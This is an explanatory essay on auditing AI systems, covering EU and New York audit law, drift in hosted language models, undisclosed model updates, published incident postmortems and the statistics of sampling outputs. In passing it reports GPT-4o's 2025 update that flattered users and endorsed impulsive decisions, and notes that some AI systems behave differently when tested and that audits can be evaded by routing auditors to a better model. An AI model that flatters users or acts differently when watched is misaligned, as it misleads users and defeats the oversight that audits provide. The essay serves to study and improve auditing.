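Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. To protect the auditor's independence, the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform must respond within a month and explain why it rejects any recommendation it doesn't follow. It must also publish the report and its response.

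The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act appeared in late 2024. Some included negative conclusions about particular duties, so a paying client doesn't always get a clean result. But many of the duties are vague. For example, the law requires platforms to assess "systemic risks" without saying how thorough the assessment has to be, and auditors have relied partly on the platforms' own benchmarks. Auditors of high-risk AI systems will have similar trouble with Article 15 of the AI Act.

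The Commission opened its best-known enforcement case, against the social network X, in December 2023, before any audit report existed, and fined the company €120 million two years later. X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The case shows that a public authority could establish these breaches by itself, but because of its timing it can't show whether auditors would have caught them.

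The last of the three breaches matters to sceptics who would rather rely on researchers than paid auditors. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, and since October 2025 they have been able to apply for non-public data. Burnat and Davidson cite it as a way to increase independent detection. They also cite their earlier finding that technical restrictions at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta prevented outsiders from verifying what the companies reported. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right to test high-risk systems.

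### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for an audit of the hiring tool. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants or staff have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

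*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has broken the law. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define which tools it covers.

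The published audits don't help job applicants much either. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on a study Consumer Reports carried out with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

Even a perfect audit under this law would reveal little about quality, because it measures only whether a tool favours some groups by race and sex. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest share. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. If a software fault then made the tool select applicants at random, it would choose about the same share of men and women. The ratio would rise to nearly 1, and the next annual audit would look better than the last.

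In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's public auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city department responsible had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

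### The defenders' reply

Defenders of third-party audits point out that Europe kept paid testers after PIP and Volkswagen, but told notified bodies to make unannounced visits and take samples, and moved part of the emissions test onto the road. On this view, the scandals are a reason to end announced visits and predictable tests, but not to abandon outside auditors. That seems right but incomplete, since New York's audits were annual from the start and repetition alone didn't make them effective.

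Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing, where companies have long paid the firms that examine their accounts. They want governments to require AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight. The United States moved toward such oversight of financial audits after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A public board now inspects the work of listed companies' auditors, though the companies still pay them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that trust in auditing depends on professionalism and independence, which auditors and others have to build over time; AI auditors have had little time to do so.

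In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. These auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random group of plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution.

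The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. It also involved pollution, which has a numerical limit and an accepted method of measurement. Still, it suggests that the sceptics are right about the incentive and that a regulator can fix it without abolishing private auditors. The AI Act partly fixes it for the few systems where the Commission, not the provider, picks the notified body.

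### What changes when the product is software

Most degradation of AI systems won't involve fraud. A provider whose hiring tool has drifted often doesn't know it, and has no reason to hide anything from an auditor who gives a month's notice. Announced audits can therefore find more at honest companies than the PIP case suggests. The diesel case is more relevant, because a predictable test also misleads people who aren't cheating.

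A test result stays valid much longer for an implant than for the hiring tool. If an inspector had bought ten PIP implants in 2005 and tested them, the findings would have remained true of those implants permanently. A test of the hiring tool covers the version that ran that day, and the provider can replace it overnight. Surprise visits every five years were a real improvement for implants but would do little for software that changes every month.

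On the other hand, surprise checks on software can be cheap, since an auditor can use an ordinary customer account instead of visiting a factory. The provider of an online tool can also make repairs more easily, without a recall like Volkswagen's, which brought millions of cars into garages.

Surprise tests don't help if the software can detect them, as Volkswagen's could. Some AI systems also behave differently when they are being tested. A dishonest provider could identify the auditor's account and send its requests to a better model than other customers get.

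Auditors can do a check on software similar to the one on raw materials. If the hiring tool sends every CV to another company's model, that company bills the provider for it. Suppose the tool ranked 100,000 applicants in March but the bill covers only 40,000 CVs. Something else must have ranked the other 60,000, perhaps a cheaper model, and the auditor can ask what it was and whether anyone has tested it. PIP falsified its invoices, which is a reason to get the billing figures directly from the model's supplier.

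## How often deployed AI systems change between audits

A certificate for a high-risk biometric system can last four years, and even quarterly testing leaves about 90 days between tests. How much these gaps matter depends on how much quality changes during them. Most published measurements cover general-purpose models and the products built on them, because any customer can send these models questions. The measurements are also relevant to high-risk systems, since a hiring tool that sends CVs to a general-purpose model is affected when that model changes. The best evidence on systems that stay the same while conditions around them change comes from hospitals.

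### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early measurement is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared how the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, answered the same questions. The first draft tested them on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at maths.

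An earlier test asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports results for the same versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it wasn't. Both were poor at the task throughout. The article distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper training. It reports a change in GPT-4's behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

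Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50%, so the March version of GPT-4 did better than that. The critics probably got a different result because they used different composites. They left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version could have recognised the easy composites and guessed the rest.

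The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, although the instructions still asked it to think step by step. Those instructions had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but made almost no difference in June. This supports the critics' view that the model's behaviour had changed rather than its ability. Even so, a company whose product relied on the March instructions would have had a problem. AI as Normal Technology likewise argues that a change in behaviour can break a working product even if the ability is still there.

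Other results were mixed. GPT-4 improved at questions that required combining several facts, and Chen and colleagues cite the ChatLog project, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found mostly shifts of less than 5%. Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered separately under different dates, so their results show how much two versions can differ, but not whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

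### Changes behind an unchanged name

Companies that host language models give each one an endpoint, an address to which customers' software sends requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints from 10 companies every hour over more than four months. It tracked some endpoints for only part of that time, so the average was a little under three months.

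A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some endpoints report the highest of these probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the reported probabilities. A change to the model usually affects all its parameters, so even this meaningless request tends to give different probabilities afterwards.

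The values also fluctuate when nobody has changed anything, partly because the model processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests. The researchers therefore compared averages. For each token, they took the mean logarithm of its probability over 24 hourly readings (a) and over the next 24 (b). The size of the shift, S, is the average difference across all n tokens they saw:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

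The researchers flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. With natural logarithms, an S of 1 means that the probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule therefore ignores small changes, although the method could detect a single step of extra training in laboratory tests with small models. The researchers estimate that checking one endpoint every hour for a year costs 14 cents, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

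Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once within a year and would change three or four times, on average, during a four-year certificate. But the rate varied widely. Endpoints at one hosting company, Fireworks, changed 2.2 times a year on average, while 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A host can compress these models or run them on different software, so they may be less stable than customers expect.

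The researchers did not test whether the answers got worse, so none of this shows that quality fell. At one endpoint the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens into text. Other alarms could come from new chips, a repaired fault or a better model. When the researchers asked some of the companies what had happened, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

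The rate may also differ elsewhere, because the method needs endpoints that report probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, reported them. The method can also miss a change that affects only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop writing sooner. For an auditor, an alarm is mainly a reason to run a proper accuracy test that week.

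### What model suppliers disclose

Suppliers announce many replacements, and some are clear improvements. In September 2026, OpenAI replaced its GPT-6 Sol model with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored 4 points higher on the firm's general index and gave made-up answers at a rate of 54%, down from 60%. It also produced roughly 10% to 30% more output. A provider whose hiring tool always used the newest version would have had one week to test GPT-6 Sol before its replacement arrived, and a general index would not have shown whether the tool's rankings had improved.

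A supplier can also release a new model under the old name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which offered ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, or about one every two months. DeepSeek recorded the releases in its public notes, so a careful customer could have kept track of them.

Companies often disclose changes to their AI systems poorly. One study examined the public documents of nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host other companies' models. It defined a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure. The nine developers averaged 44% of the available points, and OpenAI had the highest total.

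| What the company makes public | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Release notes | 8 |
| Instructions for staying on one fixed version | 5 |
| Changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 |
| Which dated version a general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Which changes matter for safety | 2 |

The companies in the study reported new models and prices much more consistently than changes to models their customers already used. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it served was the one it had evaluated. (The study lists four companies under changes in behaviour in its text, but three in its scoring.)

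Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their results don't show how many silent updates took place. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so the scores depend somewhat on their judgement. They also found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage benchmarking. This may help explain why outsiders know so little about how often models change. The study strengthens the case for providers of high-risk systems to include an advance-notice clause in their supplier agreements.

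### Updates that made a product worse

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

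The company monitored usage and feedback over the following weekend and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

OpenAI initially said that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. An outside auditor who repeated OpenAI's own tests that weekend would probably have passed the update. OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. The company released such updates routinely, with five major ones focused on personality and helpfulness since it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT the previous May.

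A provider can also change a product without retraining the model. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

The coding assistant Claude Code had similar problems in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces several weeks of complaints to three changes, two of which were deliberate. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company explained the new default in the product, but users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. It reversed the change in April.

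The other deliberate change was an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 100 words on most final responses. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It removed the instruction immediately.

### Faults in the software around the model

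The third problem in Claude Code was a bug. To save users money, Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Instead, the software deleted it again at every following turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

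Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier, more complicated case from 2025, in which three bugs overlapped in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

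The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Engineers had accidentally exposed the third bug by removing an older workaround they thought was no longer needed.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August. Its internal tests had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

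The companies' own dates show how long each problem lasted:

| Product and problem | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) to 16 September (most platforms) | 30 to 42 |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | 28 August or 2 September, depending on the model | 3 to 8 |
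| Claude: faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 or 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: limit on length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

An annual audit could easily have missed every one of these problems. An auditor who tests on one random day per quarter has about a 5% chance of testing during a five-day fault and about a 37% chance of testing during a 34-day fault. Even an auditor who tests during a fault needs enough cases from the affected platform to detect it. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform, so a customer there would hardly have noticed the problem that users of Anthropic's own service were having.

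These cases probably make detection look easier than it usually is. Claude's users could see the bad code, and many complained in public. If a hiring tool ranked good applicants too low, employers would see nothing so obvious. The companies also chose to publish these accounts, and nobody knows how many smaller faults they fixed without publishing anything.

### Fixed systems in changing conditions

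Medicine is a good place to study drift because hospitals often learn later whether a prediction was right. The first three studies below use American hospital records, so the AI Act doesn't cover the systems they examine, but comparable tools in Europe could be high-risk under Annex I.

A sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, is a clear example of the world changing around a deployed tool. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection.) *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the tool was raising false alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that daily alerts rose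 by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker.

Drift can also be slow and affect only one aspect of quality. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, built seven models to predict sudden kidney damage in patients at US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on records from the following nine years. All seven remained good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, the traditional statistical models more than the newer machine-learning ones. An auditor who checked only how the models ranked patients would have missed this. Doctors who acted whenever the predicted risk passed 20% would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

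The people who use a system can cause a sharper fall in performance by changing how they record data. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor and colleagues (2019) studied models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die. In 2008 the hospital changed how it kept its records, so the models received data about similar patients in an unfamiliar form. One model's score fell by 0.29 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers grouped the raw entries into broader clinical concepts, such as all the ways of recording blood pressure, the score fell by only 0.06. Both this study and the one on kidney damage used stored records, so neither measured harm to patients from a tool in use.

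A model's accuracy can also hold steady when its inputs change a great deal. In *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data*, Kore and colleagues (2024) examined chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19. Their software could detect that the images had changed, but the accuracy of the model reading them stayed roughly the same. An annual accuracy test would have been enough for that model during this period, and an alarm based only on the inputs would have triggered an unnecessary review.

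## What a sample of outputs can show about quality

An auditor can rarely check every output, so audits of accuracy usually use a sample. Some limits on what the sample can show are arithmetic, and others depend on where the auditor got the cases and the correct answers.

A hypothetical tool sorts chest X-rays into "urgent" and "can wait", so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. Its provider declares an accuracy of 92%. Software like this is a medical device, and it would be a high-risk system under Annex I if EU device law requires an outside check. On one day in March, an auditor runs the tool on 1,000 X-rays that radiologists have already labelled, and it sorts 920 correctly.

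### Margins of error

A different set of 1,000 X-rays would have given a slightly different count. The standard error (SE) measures how much such results typically vary. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of cases:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.0736 / 1,000), or about 0.0086. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 1.7 percentage points. The tool's accuracy on X-rays of this kind is therefore probably between 90.3% and 93.7%. If many auditors repeated the exercise with new samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true figure.

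The margin shrinks slowly, because n is under a square root, so halving it takes four times as many cases. It also grows quickly for small groups. If 50 of the patients are over 85 and the tool is right for 46 of them, the accuracy is again 92%, but the margin is 7.5 points. The tool might be nearly perfect for these patients or wrong for one in seven. (The simple formula is rough for so few cases. A more careful one gives a range from 81% to 97%.)

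*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that already had EU approval as a medical device on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Only 21 of them had a collapsed lung visible on the X-ray, and the tool found 90% of these. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 71% to 97%.

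The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the auditor's 1,000 X-rays are four images each from 250 patients, and the tool is either right on all four or wrong on all four. The sample then provides only as much information as 250 independent cases, and the margin doubles to 3.4 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

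Systems built on language models add another source of noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor can ask each question several times and average the scores, but this doesn't remove the noise from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, even unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. Miller also advises against steadying scores by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the answers are. This advice matters for an audit because customers use the product at its normal temperature.

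### Detecting a fall in accuracy

If the tool's accuracy falls from 92% to 90% over the following year, a hospital that X-rays 60,000 patients a year will get 1,200 more wrong answers. The auditor returns, tests the tool on new X-rays, and compares the result with the first one. Both results have a margin of error, so the difference between them is less certain than either.

Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to two separate samples of right-or-wrong answers, gives the number of cases needed each time:

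n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance, called the test's power, of noticing a fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.92 and p₂ = 0.90, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 labelled X-rays in each year. With 1,000 in each year, the auditor would notice the fall only about 35% of the time.

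The auditor could instead compare the new result with the declared 92%. This would reduce the number of cases needed to about 1,540 if the declared figure were exact, but the provider presumably estimated it from a sample too.

Running the same X-rays again can be much cheaper. Difficult images tend to be difficult both times, so much of the noise from the choice of cases cancels out. Suppose that a new software version gets 3% of the X-rays wrong that the old one got right, and 1% right that the old one got wrong. The net fall is again 2 points, and the auditor needs

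n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 + 0.01 − 0.02²) / 0.02²

or about 780 cases. The saving depends on how many answers change in both directions. If 6% turn wrong and 4% turn right, the auditor needs nearly 2,000.

Reusing cases has drawbacks. Like the casino provider's repeated photographs, old X-rays can reveal a bad update but not drift. Test cases can also leak into training data. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) warn in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that this may make tests of general-purpose models less reliable, and the same could happen with the X-ray tool. If its accuracy on new patients has fallen to 90%, but the provider has trained it on a quarter of the test images and it now gets all of those right, it will score 92.5%, and the auditor will conclude that it has improved slightly.

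### Rare failures

A sample can miss rare but serious errors. Suppose the tool might occasionally read an image upside down and give a meaningless answer, but this never happens in 1,000 sampled cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the auditor can't rule out any rate below that. At the hospital with 60,000 X-rays a year, there could be up to 180 such failures.

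Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit for its true rate is 3/n when n is more than about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that this "rule of three" also works for subgroups, such as one sex or age group.

Only cases in which the failure could have occurred count towards n, so a test for missed collapsed lungs can count only patients who have one. If the condition is as common as in the study by Basar and colleagues, 1,000 X-rays will include about 22 collapsed lungs. Even if the tool finds all 22, the result is compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 13%. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 collapsed lungs, which would mean going through more than 13,000 ordinary X-rays.

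The auditor can sensibly collect difficult cases on purpose instead, but the overall accuracy on those cases does not show how accurate the system is on the hospital's usual mix of cases. The auditor should therefore report the two results separately.

### The date of the test

A larger sample makes the result for one day more precise, but it doesn't show how the system performs on other days. With yearly audits, a lasting fault that begins at a random time goes unexamined for six months on average. If the fault lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, the hospital gets about 600 extra wrong answers in that time. The next audit may also miss the fault, since an auditor with 1,000 new cases has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a drop that size.

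Temporary faults are even easier to miss. A fault that lasts three weeks has about a 6% chance (21 in 365) of overlapping with a one-day audit. Testing a million X-rays that day instead of 1,000 wouldn't raise that chance. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for the most capable general-purpose systems, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

### Test cases and real patients

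The calculations so far assume that the auditor drew the X-rays at random from the ones the tool handles in practice, which auditors of AI systems often can't do. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to this kind of analysis, written for NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guide, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Neither measure covers questions unlike those in the test.

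The choice of cases can make a tool look more useful than it is. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues, 2025) tested TRIA, a Brazilian triage tool much like the invented one. (TRIA's maker paid for the study and employs several of the researchers.) The researchers deliberately chose 568 normal X-rays and 477 abnormal ones from a university hospital. The tool was right in 85.4% of cases, and by the study's figures about 84% of the X-rays it flagged were abnormal. In a hospital where one X-ray in ten is abnormal, only about 40% of the X-rays flagged by a tool with the same error rates would be abnormal, because there would be many more normal X-rays for it to flag by mistake.

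The 85.4% also comes from the best of four methods of combining the tool's scores. The method that imitated the commercial product was significantly less accurate, so a buyer who saw only the 85.4% would expect too much.

Basar and colleagues had a different selection problem. They needed a CT scan of every patient to check the X-ray against, and doctors don't order CT scans for everyone. They note that their patients may have been sicker than those who normally get a chest X-ray.

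### Wrong and late labels

An auditor measures how often the tool agrees with the labels, but labels can be wrong. Castilla and colleagues had a language model turn the radiologists' written reports into labels. A radiologist checked 300 reports and found that the labels were 98% accurate.

A 2% error rate in the labels can hide a real change in a tool's accuracy or make it look as if one has happened. Suppose the invented tool is right in 92% of cases, and 2% of the labels are wrong at random. The tool scores 0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.02, or 90.3%, where the second term covers cases in which the tool and the label make the same mistake. If last year's labels were perfect, the auditor would see a fall of nearly 2 points in a tool that hadn't changed. Testing more cases would make the auditor more confident of the wrong conclusion. The 98% also measures only how well the language model read the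 radiologists' reports, which may themselves contain mistakes.

What counts as a correct answer sometimes depends on the question being asked. In the study by Basar and colleagues, radiologists first used the CT scan to establish what was wrong with the patient, then decided whether it was visible on the X-ray. The study didn't count findings that weren't visible, such as lung nodules smaller than 6 mm, as misses. This is a fair test of how well the tool reads X-rays, but measuring how many patients with nodules it would catch would probably give a lower figure from the same images.

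The most reliable labels often arrive late. A hospital may learn a year later that a patient whose X-ray the tool marked "can wait" had a tumour. By waiting for such outcomes, an auditor can measure well how the tool performed last year, but judging how it is performing this month requires relying on a radiologist's opinion.

### Quality that nobody defined

Two tools can both be right in 92% of cases and still be very different to work with. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 X-rays are urgent. One tool finds all 100 but raises 80 false alarms. The other raises no false alarms but misses 80 of the urgent cases. Radiologists would put up with the first tool's false alarms, but they should refuse to use the second because it misses so many urgent cases.

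High accuracy scores can be misleading for real products too. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* cites a study of 278 X-rays in which a tool was right in 95% of cases but found only 48% of the abnormalities. The tool that Basar and colleagues tested was right about collapsed lungs in 98% of cases, but a tool that never reported a collapsed lung would have been right in 97.8%. The test of GPT-4 that used only prime numbers had a similar flaw.

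Systems that write text are even harder to grade, because there is no single correct version of a draft X-ray report, for example. A common solution is to have another model grade the outputs. That model makes its own mistakes, which have the same effect as wrong labels, and its supplier may replace it between audits. An auditor who uses such a model should keep its version fixed and have experts regrade some of the outputs.

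The best recent evidence on this problem comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compared 53 general-purpose models on 56 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank the models in a similar order, but benchmarks for the same safety quality often agreed only weakly. Some agreed more closely with benchmarks in the same format than with benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Companies often publish the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as the only bias result for a new model, but that score ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

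Two bias benchmarks can agree only weakly without either being bad, because researchers can have good reasons to define bias differently. But a company that switches benchmarks between audits could report a rise or fall in "bias" that reflects only the new definition.

Many benchmarks also lack statistical rigor. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever cases are easy to get.

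Some qualities have no test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared nearly 195,000 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the AI Act. Most of the relevant questions concerned made-up answers, and none concerned evading human oversight. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren adds that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harmful interactions.

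### What auditors gain from more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, and distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column applies them to the X-ray tool.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could reveal about the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | How often it is right on the auditor's cases |
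| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind each answer | Whether it is becoming less certain about urgent cases |
| White-box | The whole model, including its parameters, and the ability to retrain it | Whether it relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of the image |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, details of deployment, and the provider's own test results | Whether the test images were in the training data, and which version ran when |

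Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can't guarantee how a black-box system will behave from any finite number of queries without making further assumptions. Queries can show that a failure exists, but finding no failures is weaker evidence that the system has none. An auditor with black-box access also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter catches most of a model's mistakes, the auditor sees only the combined result and may not notice that the model has become worse.

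Basar and colleagues had the tool's yes-or-no answers and the boxes it drew around suspicious areas, but not the scores behind them, so they couldn't check whether the scores matched the real risk or how a different threshold would have performed. The missing scores matter for detecting degradation because scores can drift for months before they cross the threshold and change any answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Outputs come from the system the provider built, which may differ from the one its documents describe. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

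Newer experiments suggest that access to a model's internals adds less than one might expect. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as the auditor. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and mixed them with 8 clean models. Using only queries, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Seeing the parameters of two clean neural networks barely improved its description of them.

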